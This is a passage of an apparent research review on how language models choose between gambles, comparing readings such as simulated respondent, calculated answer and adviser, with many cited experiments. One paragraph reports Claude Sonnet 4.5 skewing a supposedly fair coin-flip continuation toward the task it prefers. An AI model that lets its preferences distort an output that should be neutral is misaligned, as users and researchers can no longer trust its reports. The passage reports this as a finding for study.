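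The routes lead to different predictions about a gamble that appears in no paper, such as a 5% chance of $37. A model that had only memorized results might have stored that Tversky and Kahneman's students valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, but that alone wouldn't give it a value for the $37 gamble. If the model had learned prospect theory well enough to apply it, it could scale the $14 down to about $5.20, well above the expected value of $1.85. A model that had learned from people writing about raffles and lottery tickets would also overvalue the gamble, without using any theory.

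New numbers can thus reveal memorized answers, but they can't distinguish a model that applies the theory from one that has picked up the habits the theory describes. Telling them apart requires a situation where the theory predicts nothing unusual but people still behave oddly.

Horton and colleagues don't object to a model having learned from the literature, provided that it learned well. They compare an economics student who has memorized that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and is lost when the payoffs change, with one who understands equilibrium and can find one in a new game. This is a fair defense of using models to forecast, but a model that applies prospect theory because it has learned the theory provides no new evidence that the theory is true. Researchers would also most like to use simulated participants in new settings, since, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate,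 Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out, such participants are useful only for problems on which nobody has data yet.

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) argues that models absorbed human habits along with the language, rather than simply memorizing the experiments. It found that the effect of describing a choice as a gain or a loss varied from one verbal scenario to another, and took this as proof. The variation is evidence against a model reciting one textbook result everywhere, but it is weaker evidence against uneven memory, because a model may have seen some scenarios far more often than others.

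### When a model recognizes the experiment

Memorization is a particular problem with famous experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes two ways a model could reproduce a human result without simulating anybody's decision. It might identify the experiment and produce the behavior the experiment is known for, or it might repeat the published percentages. The paper uses the term *paradigm-label gating* for an effect that appears when and only when the prompt names the experiment. That pattern could also occur without memorization, because the name may hint at the expected behavior to a model that has never read about the study.

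A better test changes the experiment so that the remembered answer becomes a bad one. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing. In the changed version, the responder gets 40 points for refusing, so accepting an offer of 37 earns 3 points fewer than refusing. Both versions present fixed offers from 10 to 50 points, so every model faces some offers in the changed version where the remembered answer earns fewer points. The study also asks each model, outside the game, whether it can name the experiment. A lottery study could keep the format of Holt and Laury's list but change the payoffs so that the usual switching row no longer suits anyone with ordinary human caution.

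Whether a model recognizes a study is a poor predictor of whether it reproduces the human answers. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), models played the participants in published studies. Two models identified the trust game, a well-known test of whether people will hand money to a stranger, in most runs, but neither reproduced how people play it. On another study, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b reproduced the human answers without identifying the source. Paraphrasing the materials or removing identifying details changed the scores by at most 5.2 percentage points. Models reproduced the best-known experiments worst, which is hard to explain if imitation comes mainly from recall.

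Horton and colleagues ran checks of this kind on a classic fairness question. In 1986, Kahneman and co-authors asked people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, and about 82% called it unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as characters with six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and the characters on the right were more tolerant of the increase. They then translated the question into ten languages, replaced the shovels with other goods, such as bread before a holiday, and asked GPT-4 to write versions designed to produce different answers. The political ordering held, except that in the translations "liberal" characters were slightly more tolerant than moderates, perhaps because the word means something else in other countries. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the snow shovel example, but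 a model that had only memorized which political labels go with which views on markets would also pass these checks.

### Boxes with and without risk

The lottery experiment in *Homo silicus* is more informative because it includes a situation in which prospect theory predicts nothing unusual. It follows Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), which asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes hold $25 and 10 hold nothing. Under the lottery rule, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays out its contents, so the set offers a 90% chance of $25. Under the *mirror* rule, the experimenter pays the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain, so anyone who values the set at $18 has made a mistake, however much they dislike risk.

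Oprea's 184 main participants valued gains and losses under both rules. They showed prospect theory's fourfold pattern in the lotteries, and the pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors. People who deviated more in the lotteries also deviated more in the mirrors (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of what economists take for attitudes to risk comes from people using rough shortcuts because complicated objects are hard to value.

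Horton and colleagues gave the same two kinds of box to five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and a DeepSeek model. They used a prize or loss of $50 and 19 probabilities from 5% to 95%, where Oprea had used five. They also varied the character the model was assigned, using the prompts "you are very bad at math", "you are average at math" and "you are a mathematical genius", plus a version with no character. If the fourfold pattern comes from struggling with complexity, the characters who are worse at math should show more of it. They ran every combination ten times, which produced 15,200 answers.

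The two rules gave similar results for every model and character. Either the fourfold pattern appeared in both the lotteries and the mirrors, or the answers stayed near the expected value in both. The two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Haiku 3, showed the pattern strongly. The other three mostly answered with the expected value, and showed the pattern most clearly when the prompt described them as very bad at math.

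If the fourfold pattern in a model's choices reflected the model's own attitude to risk, it should have disappeared when the risk was removed. The pattern remained, which fits better with the model reproducing how people handle a confusing question.

But the stronger models' default choices are hard to explain on the simulated-respondent view. Oprea's participants deviated from expected value in the lotteries, so a good forecast of an unspecified participant should deviate as well. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the DeepSeek model mostly gave the expected value, both when the prompt assigned no character and when it described someone average at math. They could imitate a struggling participant when asked to.

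### Noise, memory and the dispute over the boxes

Horton and colleagues consider whether noise or memorization could explain their result. They reject noise because random answers should have made some of the fitted lines slope the wrong way, and none did. They think the models are unlikely to have memorized Oprea's paper, because it became widely known only in 2024 and because the new experiment used different amounts and probabilities. A model might instead have learned the pattern from decades of lottery research and applied it to anything that looked like a lottery. But the stronger models' answers changed with the character's mathematical ability, and Horton and colleagues found no well-established link in the literature between ability and the fourfold pattern that a model could have copied. They conclude that the models learned from many examples how people cope with complicated choices.

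A dispute over Oprea's human data casts doubt on the argument about noise. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analyzed those data, and Simonsohn summarized their findings on the research blog Data Colada. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued the mirrors at their expected value and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of participants, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance.

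Simonsohn also showed that careless answers can produce a fourfold pattern by themselves. Suppose that some fraction w of answers about a $50 prize are random amounts between $0 and $50, which average $25, and that the rest equal the expected value. If p is the chance of winning, the average answer differs from the expected value by

w × 25 + (1 − w) × 50p − 50p = w(25 − 50p)

With w = 0.4, and without assuming any attitude to risk, the calculation values a 10% chance of a gain $8 too high and a 90% chance $8 too low. For losses, the signs are reversed.

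Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among the same error-free participants, the average value of the mirrors still differed from the expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about three quarters of the individual deviations were in that direction. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors also remained. Oprea added that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, whose error rates fell as they answered them.

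The reply shows that the pattern persists after the confused participants are excluded, but it does not show that the remaining pattern reflects more than carelessness. Random answers shift the average, and when probabilities are small or large, most of them err in the direction prospect theory predicts. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, also attributes the correlation to noise, since someone who answers carelessly in one task is likely to do so in the other. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, uses a separate test and traces the mirror anomalies mainly to people who chose at random.

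The same formula undermines what Horton and colleagues say about noise in models. Answers pulled toward the middle of the range would produce lines that slope the right way every time, in both lotteries and mirrors. Averaging thousands of runs wouldn't remove that pull. A model told that it is very bad at math might well name a vague, middling amount, because a writer would portray such a person that way. It would then be simulating a person's poor arithmetic rather than human attitudes to risk.

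Answers at even odds could help distinguish guesses centered on the middle from predictions of what a survey participant would say. For a 50% chance of $50, such guesses would average about $25, the expected value. Tversky and Kahneman's students valued a 50% chance of $100 at $36, which corresponds to $18 for a $50 prize.

The argument that the models are not relying on memory also has a gap. According to Data Colada, Oprea's paper highlights that people with technical degrees and high scores on a reasoning test show smaller anomalies, which is close to the link that Horton and colleagues could not find. The journal version probably came too late to influence most of the five models, although earlier drafts had circulated under another title. But a model would hardly need the paper to predict that someone who is bad at math will make calculation errors.

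Horton and colleagues say that only human data, not their simulation, can settle whether Oprea or the critics are right about people. Either way, the mirror result is still evidence against a taste for risk in the models. The weaker models would resemble ordinary participants if Oprea is right and confused ones if the critics are.

### Learning from what people say

Economists generally trust what people do over what they say, and a language model learns from text, so it might seem to learn only what people say. Horton and colleagues call this objection "only superficially persuasive" because much of the text records actions, such as purchases and ratings, and much of it consists of people explaining their real intentions to others. They give the example of one coauthor's parent, who runs a construction company and reads other negotiators' price limits upside down from their papers. They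 point out that models can now learn from this anecdote because it is in a public paper.

The objection has some merit for lotteries, because Holt and Laury's participants were more cautious when large payoffs were real than when they were hypothetical. A model that had learned mainly from hypothetical answers would underestimate how cautious people are when real money is at stake.

That is a problem for anyone who wants to forecast behavior with models. It is less of a problem for the simulated-respondent view, under which the model only predicts what a participant would answer, and a participant gives a hypothetical answer to a hypothetical question. A researcher could test this view by presenting the large payoffs twice, once as hypothetical and once with a statement that the experimenters will really pay. A model that forecasts participants well should become more cautious in the second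 version. A model answering for itself has less reason to change, since it receives nothing in either case.

A related objection is that a model's human-like choices may come from a process that has nothing in common with the one in people, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns. This would matter to someone studying the causes of loss aversion in a model, but a forecaster doesn't need to dislike losses to predict that participants will avoid them.

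### Whether a post-trained model is still predicting people

The log-loss argument applies to base models, whereas post-training rewards a model for being a good assistant. Training to predict text explains how a model learned to imitate survey participants, but it doesn't show that the model is doing so when someone asks it about a gamble without specifying a participant.

Horton and colleagues describe models as being more like random number generators than estimators. If millions of people had reported random numbers between 0 and 1, they say, a model trained on the reports would produce any number in that range about equally often. That is what log loss rewards, but GPT-4o failed to produce even a 70/30 split for Jang and colleagues. (How far post-training changes the match with human choices is a separate, measurable question.)

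Horton and colleagues' own results also count against the idea that the default choice is a forecast of people. They gave four models the *dictator game*, in which one player decides how to divide money between herself and another. In one version, with 100 points counted as a dollar, she can keep $6 and give $4, or keep $3 and give $7. With no persona in the prompt, the models' choices differed considerably from those of the original participants, even though the study was almost certainly in the training data. Llama 3 70B tended to be selfish, and the other three tended to maximize the total. Horton and colleagues conclude that models without personas would predict people poorly in new games of this kind. Predictions improved when the models were assigned a mix of personas, some selfish and some concerned with the total or with fairness, in proportions chosen to fit the human data. In a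 second set of games, this roughly halved the squared error, from 0.182 to 0.094.

Defenders of the simulated-respondent view can reply that post-training doesn't end the simulation and only selects who is being simulated. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of this idea, in which fine-tuning works like updating on evidence. The base model has many hypotheses h about who is writing a text x. Training it to give the response y strengthens the hypotheses that predicted y:

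P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h | x) · P(y | x, h)

Suppose a base model assigns a 95% probability to the writer being a survey participant and 5% to the writer being an AI assistant. Suppose also that, when offered a sure $10 or a 50% chance of $24, participants take the sure $10 in 70% of cases and AI assistants take it in 10%. The model will then choose the sure $10 in 67% of cases. If post-training reverses the two probabilities, it will do so in only 13%. The model is still predicting what the writer would choose, but the writer is now most likely an AI assistant.

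This reply keeps the claim that the model is predicting but gives up the claim that it is predicting a survey participant, unless the Assistant's attitude to gambles itself comes from people. There is some reason to think it does. Marks and colleagues review work by Lu and co-authors that identified the Assistant character with a direction in models' internal activity, close to helpful, professional human types. The same direction already existed in the base models, where it seems to represent people of that kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also writes of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. If post-training includes few gambles, a model may fill in the Assistant's attitude to them from the humans it most resembles. Its answer would then predict what a careful professional would say, which is narrower than what the simulated-respondent view usually claims.

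The format of the prompt may also matter. Post-training mostly uses conversations between a user and the Assistant, and outside that format models often go back to continuing text. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a data file and wrote the rest of the file. A lottery question entered as raw text might therefore get a survey participant's answer, even if the same model would reply as the Assistant in a chat.

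Marks and colleagues nevertheless judge the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence, and one of their experiments shows why. They wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. In one example, heads means a question about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continues the text after the words "it came up". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the message, it favored whichever result led to the task it prefers, while its base model typically gave the two sides about equal chances. Because the coin flip is in the user's part of the text, the model's only job there is to predict a fair coin. If post-training can shift that prediction toward the Assistant's preferences, it may also shift a prediction of which lottery a participant would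 choose.

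## Two further readings: the assistant's advice and the calculated answer

Three of the five models in Horton and colleagues' box experiment mostly answered with the expected value, which poorly predicts people's answers. Under the own-disposition view, these models are risk neutral, but they may instead have treated the question as a math problem. On the *correct-answer reading*, a model calculates which option pays more on average and names it, as it would name the larger of two fractions.

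Post-training also teaches a model to help users, so it may treat a question about a gamble as a request for advice. On this *adviser reading*, a cautious answer reflects what the model has learned about good advice, and need not involve a dislike of risk or a guess about how survey participants would answer.

### The gamble as an arithmetic test

A model that calculates expected value and a model that is truly risk neutral give the same answers to ordinary lottery questions. They could differ when the stakes are somebody's life savings. A risk-neutral investor would bet all the savings on a coin flip that pays 2.1 times the stake, and would do so again after every win. A model that calculates expected value only as the solution to a textbook question would not necessarily make these bets.

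Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same three pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. Six of the models are intermediate training stages of Olmo 3, an open-weight family. Each pair appeared once with gains and once with the same amounts as losses.

| Option A | Option B | Expected value, A | Expected value, B | Who departs from expected value (gains) |
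|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 | r above 0.27 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 | r above 0.37 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | r below −0.24 |

The researchers compared the models' and people's choices with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 means that a model's choices rise and fall exactly with that chooser's. Among the leading models, the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which learned in post-training to work through problems before answering, had correlations between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5. The human correlation was only 0.14, largely because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from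 expected value.

Neither the conversational models nor the reasoning models resembled the human sample, and the reasoning models were further from it. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

Swapping the two options barely affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. The reasoning models also behaved consistently across gains and losses, while the conversational models did not. People looked more like the reasoning models on this second measure, and the way Ge and colleagues define consistency helps explain why. They count a chooser as consistent if its choice reverses when gains become losses, as expected value requires. Someone who follows prospect theory therefore scores well, because they take a sure gain of 3,500 but gamble to avoid a sure loss of 3,500. The measure doesn't isolate sensitivity to wording, since someone who accepts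 both the sure gain and the sure loss scores badly despite being cautious both times.

In another version, the models saw a history of 20 or 100 payoffs drawn from each option instead of the odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still mostly followed expected value, and Gemini 2.5 Pro departed from it somewhat more. The conversational models and most of the open-weight reasoning models moved sharply away from it. People came closer to expected value, which counts against the view that the models were simulating them.

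On the correct-answer reading, the models shift because they now have to average a long list, even though the risk is the same. If that were the only cause, 100 payoffs should be harder than 20, but many models did better with 100. Perhaps the shorter lists reflected the odds less accurately.

### Training in mathematics

The best evidence for the correct-answer reading comes from models that differ mainly in their training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaves like a conversational model, while its mathematical variant nearly always chooses the option with the higher expected value. Ge and colleagues found the same difference in a larger Qwen model and in Olmo 3. In Olmo, the difference was already there after the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers, and later stages had no systematic effect. Mathematical training appears to have changed how these models answer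 questions about risk.

Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them back. The prompt asks for the letter "plus" an explanation, so a model may have chosen its answer before calculating anything. Ge and colleagues did not test whether the order mattered. However, in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test, reasoning first generally made choices more deterministic but did not consistently bring them closer to risk neutrality.

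Three pairs of gambles are also a coarse test. Under constant relative risk aversion, any r between −0.24 and 0.27 produces the same choices between gains as r = 0, so a mildly risk-averse model could still get a perfect score. Ge and colleagues' own fit for GPT-5.1 shows how loosely the choices constrain r. Their best estimate corresponds to an r of 0.13, which is slightly risk averse, but the 95% interval runs from −0.35 to −0.28, which is risk seeking. They advise readers to treat these parameters with caution.

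### When the arithmetic gives no answer

A calculating model should behave differently when there is nothing useful to calculate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested this with the St. Petersburg game, an old puzzle in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

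½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

which is infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. Most of the 28 models also named a small amount. The median bid was $10 or $20, depending on the temperature.

The researchers then capped the game at 20 tosses, which removes the largest prizes and leaves an expected value of $21. At either temperature, at least 25 of the 28 models bid $21, more than the median bid for the unlimited game. No attitude to risk justifies paying more for the game without its largest prizes. The most likely explanation is that the models calculate the expected value when it is finite and otherwise give a number that sounds reasonable. Telling them to answer as a human often lowered the bids but left most of their response patterns unchanged.

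Ties in expected value are a more ordinary case. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine post-trained models a choice between a sure amount and a coin flip, with amounts of up to £12. Five of the newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the flip in at least 94% of cases when it had the higher expected value and in at most 10% when it had the lower. They also showed little loss aversion. But when the two expected values were equal, most of the nine models took the flip in only 11% to 38% of cases.

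Arithmetic can't break a tie, so something else must have, perhaps a slight dislike of risk, a forecast that people prefer certainty, or an adviser's rule against risks that bring no reward. The same tendency to choose the sure option in a tie would account for GPT-5.6's certainty equivalent of 9.49 tokens in the test by Mikaelson and colleagues, where a sure 10 tied with the gamble.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each outcome would feel. When rating outcomes one at a time, eight of the nine models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. If such feelings guided their choices, the models should have favored gambles that mix gains with losses. But the asymmetry largely disappeared when they chose, as one would expect if the choices came from a calculation about money.

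For some models, however, wording affects choices too much for the correct-answer reading to hold. Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, described the same risky choices either by what would be saved or by what would be lost. With no further information in the prompt, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem of this kind, one option saves 200 of 600 people for certain and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone. Both save 200 on average, so a model could calculate correctly and still choose between them by their wording, but with a gap of 79 points, the calculation can have had little effect on the choice. The six models include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Ge and colleagues put in the conversational group. The correct-answer reading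 therefore seems to suit recent reasoning models but to fail for many others.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend, though in older models. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences grew more human-like, while their answers to questions about beliefs, which usually have a correct answer, were often rational. Telling the models to decide rationally reduced their biases. That instruction would have had less effect if the models had already been trying to give the correct answer.

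### The gamble as a request for advice

The adviser reading offers another explanation for the effect of training on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. In the 2024 version of *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng found that a Mistral model trained on all three qualities described itself as risk-averse in 98% of its answers. The training examples showed how an assistant should treat a user, and a responsible assistant doesn't encourage strangers to gamble. But this explanation requires the model to keep an adviser's caution even when the prompt tells it to answer as an investor.

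Alexander and Kling explicitly put models in the adviser's role in their water-quality experiment, which did not use lotteries or measure attitudes to risk. The questions came from a published survey in which American households voted on policies, each funded by a yearly tax over five years. Each of the six models voted ten times on every combination of nine policies, ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and three household incomes, for 16,200 votes in all.

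The simplest check is whether support falls as the tax rises. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended a yes vote when the tax was $3,000, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time. GPT-4o mini still recommended yes in 87% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the policy concerned a distant watershed, but recommended yes almost regardless of the tax when it concerned the household's own. They also sometimes valued improving an entire region less than improving only the household's own watershed within it.

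The two newest models passed every such test that Alexander and Kling could score, but their valuations were far above those of the original participants. At an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5's estimates averaged about four times the human means, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times. For a modest improvement to the local watershed, the human mean was $316 a year, compared with $1,155 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $1,623 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The models' valuations also varied more with income than people's usually do. An adviser's answers can therefore be coherent without matching those of survey participants. Alexander and Kling didn't also ask the models to answer as participants, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the adviser role.

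They chose the adviser role because it changes what an inconsistency means. A person who would pay less for the whole region than for one part of it may have found the question confusing, but an adviser who recommends doing so has given bad advice, which they call "a mistake rather than a preference."

The same argument applies to lotteries, although Alexander and Kling don't make it. An adviser who recommends a sure $10 over a 50% chance of $24 hasn't made a mistake, since the client may need the money tonight. But if the adviser recommends the gamble after somebody rewords the choice, one of the two recommendations must be wrong for that client. If the model is answering as an adviser, an estimate of r describes how much caution it recommends to an unknown user, and a researcher who fits r to contradictory recommendations is averaging over errors.

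Advice does change with wording. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and asked seven models whether the user should go ahead. The same odds might be given as a 60% chance of success (gain wording) or a 40% chance of not succeeding (loss wording). The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, but it flipped between yes and no in only 0.63%. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain," most often from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. In a smaller follow-up with three of the models, rewriting the probabilities in a standard form cut the rate of change to 6.7%.

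Lottery questions usually don't let respondents express uncertainty. An adviser who would rather not commit has to say A or B, and the sure payment is easier to defend. Some of the risk aversion in published estimates might come from this restriction. Researchers could check by adding "it depends on your situation" to the list of answers and counting how often models choose it.

Models' advice depends on the client, as good advice should. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) changed only a household's answer to a question about risk tolerance. Among households whose answer changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, far more than when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

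Responsibility for others does not always make a model more cautious. In *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026) had GPT-4o mini play a game in which the safe move pays 8 and the risky move pays 9 if the other player also takes the risk, but only 1 otherwise. The model took the risk 61% of the time when playing for itself and 76% when it was also responsible for a partner, whereas people in the original experiment became more careful when responsible for a partner. But GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and the game's familiar labels, Stag and Hare, affected its choices much more than the partner did. When the labels were "Option-A" and "Option-B," these rates fell to 1% and 3%.

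### Four readings of one gamble

The earlier choice was between A, a sure $10, and B, a 50% chance of $24. A researcher could vary it by multiplying both payoffs by 100, describing B by its 50% chance of paying nothing, or naming the person who faces the choice. Naming the person is most informative when what she would do differs from what is good for her. Suppose the chooser is Ana, a habitual gambler in debt, and the prompt asks only, "Which option?"

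The prompt should also leave open whether the model is Ana or is helping her. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) found that, when models judged company filings, an investor's mindset swayed their judgment much less if the prompt assigned it to the user than if it assigned it to the assistant.

The table shows each reading on its own, using a risk-averse model for the own-disposition view. Real models may combine the readings, for example by calculating first and then choosing cautiously, as an adviser would, when the options tie.

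| Reading | Original question | Payoffs × 100 | B described by its chance of paying nothing | The chooser is Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own disposition | A, if r is above 0.21 | A, if r stays constant | A | Leans toward A, the model's default |
| Simulated respondent | A, like most participants | A, and more often if the prompt says the money is real | Shifts as people's answers do | B, as Ana would choose |
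| Correct answer | B | B | B | B |
| Adviser | Usually A, for an unknown user | A more often, because the user has more to lose | No change; a switch would be a mistake | A, because Ana needs the money |

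## Whether the choices match those of human participants

Of the four readings, only the simulated-respondent view requires a model's answers to follow human data. Comparing those answers with real participants' choices is a limited test of that view, because a model can match people without imitating them and can also imitate them inaccurately.

### What a match or a mismatch can show

If 70% of participants prefer a sure $10 to a 50% chance of $24, and a model takes the sure $10 in 70% of runs, the model may be predicting what participants would choose. It could also produce the same figure because it is risk-averse itself or because it is answering as a cautious adviser would.

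Part of the resemblance between language models' choices and people's may come from how a network learns to handle numbers, rather than from human writing. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a small model from scratch using only computer-generated arithmetic of the kind needed to work out expected values. The model's internal representations of gambles predicted people's choices better than many traditional psychological theories did. The researchers turned the representations into predictions with a formula fitted to human choices, so the model didn't choose like a person unaided.

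A mismatch is just as hard to interpret. A model may depart from human data because it has a different attitude to risk, because it calculates its answer, or because it is wrong about what people do. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people misjudged each other, predicting choices closer to risk neutrality than the ones they made themselves. A model that learned about people partly from what they write about each other could have picked up the same error.

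It helps to bring in the model's own forecast. A researcher can ask the model what it would choose, ask it separately what a participant would choose, and compare both answers with human data. If the model forecasts people correctly but chooses differently, its default choice isn't a forecast of them. If its choice and its forecast agree and are wrong in the same way, the simulated-respondent view survives the mismatch. (So does the correct-answer reading, since a model might do the same calculation both times.)

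### Models that are too rational and models that are too cautious

Liu and colleagues made this three-way comparison with models from 2024. Their human data came from a collection of more than 13,000 problems, each a choice between two gambles answered by at least 15 people. They used the 9,831 problems that stated the probabilities and gave participants feedback. Depending on the prompt, a model either predicted which gamble a person would pick or picked one for itself. The models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step.

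The table shows how strongly the answers correlated with always taking the higher expected value, and with the choices people really made.

| Model and method | Expected value: forecast | Expected value: own choice | Human choices: forecast | Human choices: own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
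| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B, direct | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B, step by step | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

People's choices correlated at 0.48 with expected value. The paper's title is therefore right about models that reasoned step by step, which followed expected value far more closely than people did. Models that answered directly followed it less closely than people did. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers best fit an account in which it treated probabilities correctly most of the time and ignored them completely in a minority of cases.

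In every row, the forecasts and the model's own choices track expected value to nearly the same degree. The simulated-respondent view predicts this similarity, so these models' distance from human data doesn't count against the view. The similarity isn't strong support for it either, because similar correlations don't prove that the two sets of answers agree on each gamble. Both prompts also stated that the chooser's goal was to maximize the dollars received, and a model that took this literally would calculate expected value both when making its own choices and when forecasting other people's.

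Two further results suggest that GPT-4o's forecasts weren't pure calculation. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict a monkey's choices using step-by-step reasoning, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with expected value, compared with 0.96 or 0.97 for its forecasts about men and women of various ages. The monkey forecasts also correlated better with real human choices (0.63) than the forecasts about people did (0.53 to 0.55). GPT-4o could depict a less rational chooser, but it overestimated how rational people are.

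The other result comes from a task of inferring someone's preferences from their choices, such as judging how much a person likes black candies after seeing which bag they took. GPT-4o's judgments, again with step-by-step reasoning, correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. The model seems to have learned how people interpret other people's choices much better than how people choose.

The opposite error appears in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took lottery surveys from four cities and described each of the 1,307 participants to two OpenAI models by age, gender, education, income and city. The models answered the same lottery questions in each participant's place. The Nanjing survey used Holt and Laury's list with the original payoffs. The researchers estimated r, the coefficient of relative risk aversion,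 from the answers.

| City | Participants | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Some of these gaps are very large. One Sydney lottery paid 20 or 0.50 with equal probability, for an expected value of 10.25. Someone with the participants' average r would value it as much as a sure payment of 7.30, but someone with GPT-4o's average r for the same people would value it only as much as a sure 1.70.

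GPT-4o was more risk averse than the human participants in every location, but o1-mini was less risk averse than those in Hong Kong, who made up 997 of the 1,307 participants. Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both models are more risk averse than people. Switching the prompts to Chinese for Hong Kong and Nanjing moved the models' estimates further from the participants', although most of the participants' answers there had been collected in Chinese.

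The models were this cautious even though the prompts told them to focus on differences in expected value. The prompts also told them to give only their final choice, so GPT-4o could not write out calculations first. The other model, the reasoning model o1-mini, had a lower r than GPT-4o in all four cities, though the difference was not significant in Dhaka. This fits the differences between direct and step-by-step answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment and between conversational and reasoning models on other gambles.

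Song and colleagues' prompts asked the models to simulate human participants, and the models still got the participants' choices wrong. So whenever a model's default choice doesn't match human data, the model may be simulating people badly.

### Loss aversion near 1

Loss aversion gives a sharper comparison, because published human studies put the loss-aversion coefficient, lambda, at about 2 on average. Marks and Vollberg tested nine post-trained models in June 2026 and estimated lambdas from 0.88 to 1.59. In the two models they studied most closely, GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5, lambda was reliably above 1 but never exceeded 1.28.

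The prompt told each model that it was a participant in a decision-making study and should select the option it would prefer. If a lottery question alone makes a model predict a survey participant's answers, this prompt should have done so even more reliably, and the answers should have shown a participant's dislike of losses. A model that weighs gains and losses as plain amounts of money has a lambda of 1.

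But the benchmark lambda of 2 comes mostly from laboratory and student samples. A model with a lambda near 1 might predict reasonably well the choices of the general US population that Wang, Camerer and their co-authors surveyed. The stakes were also small, at no more than £12, while Tversky and Kahneman's best-known question involved a loss of $100. The estimates do count against the idea that these models repeat the textbook value.

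### What post-training does to the match

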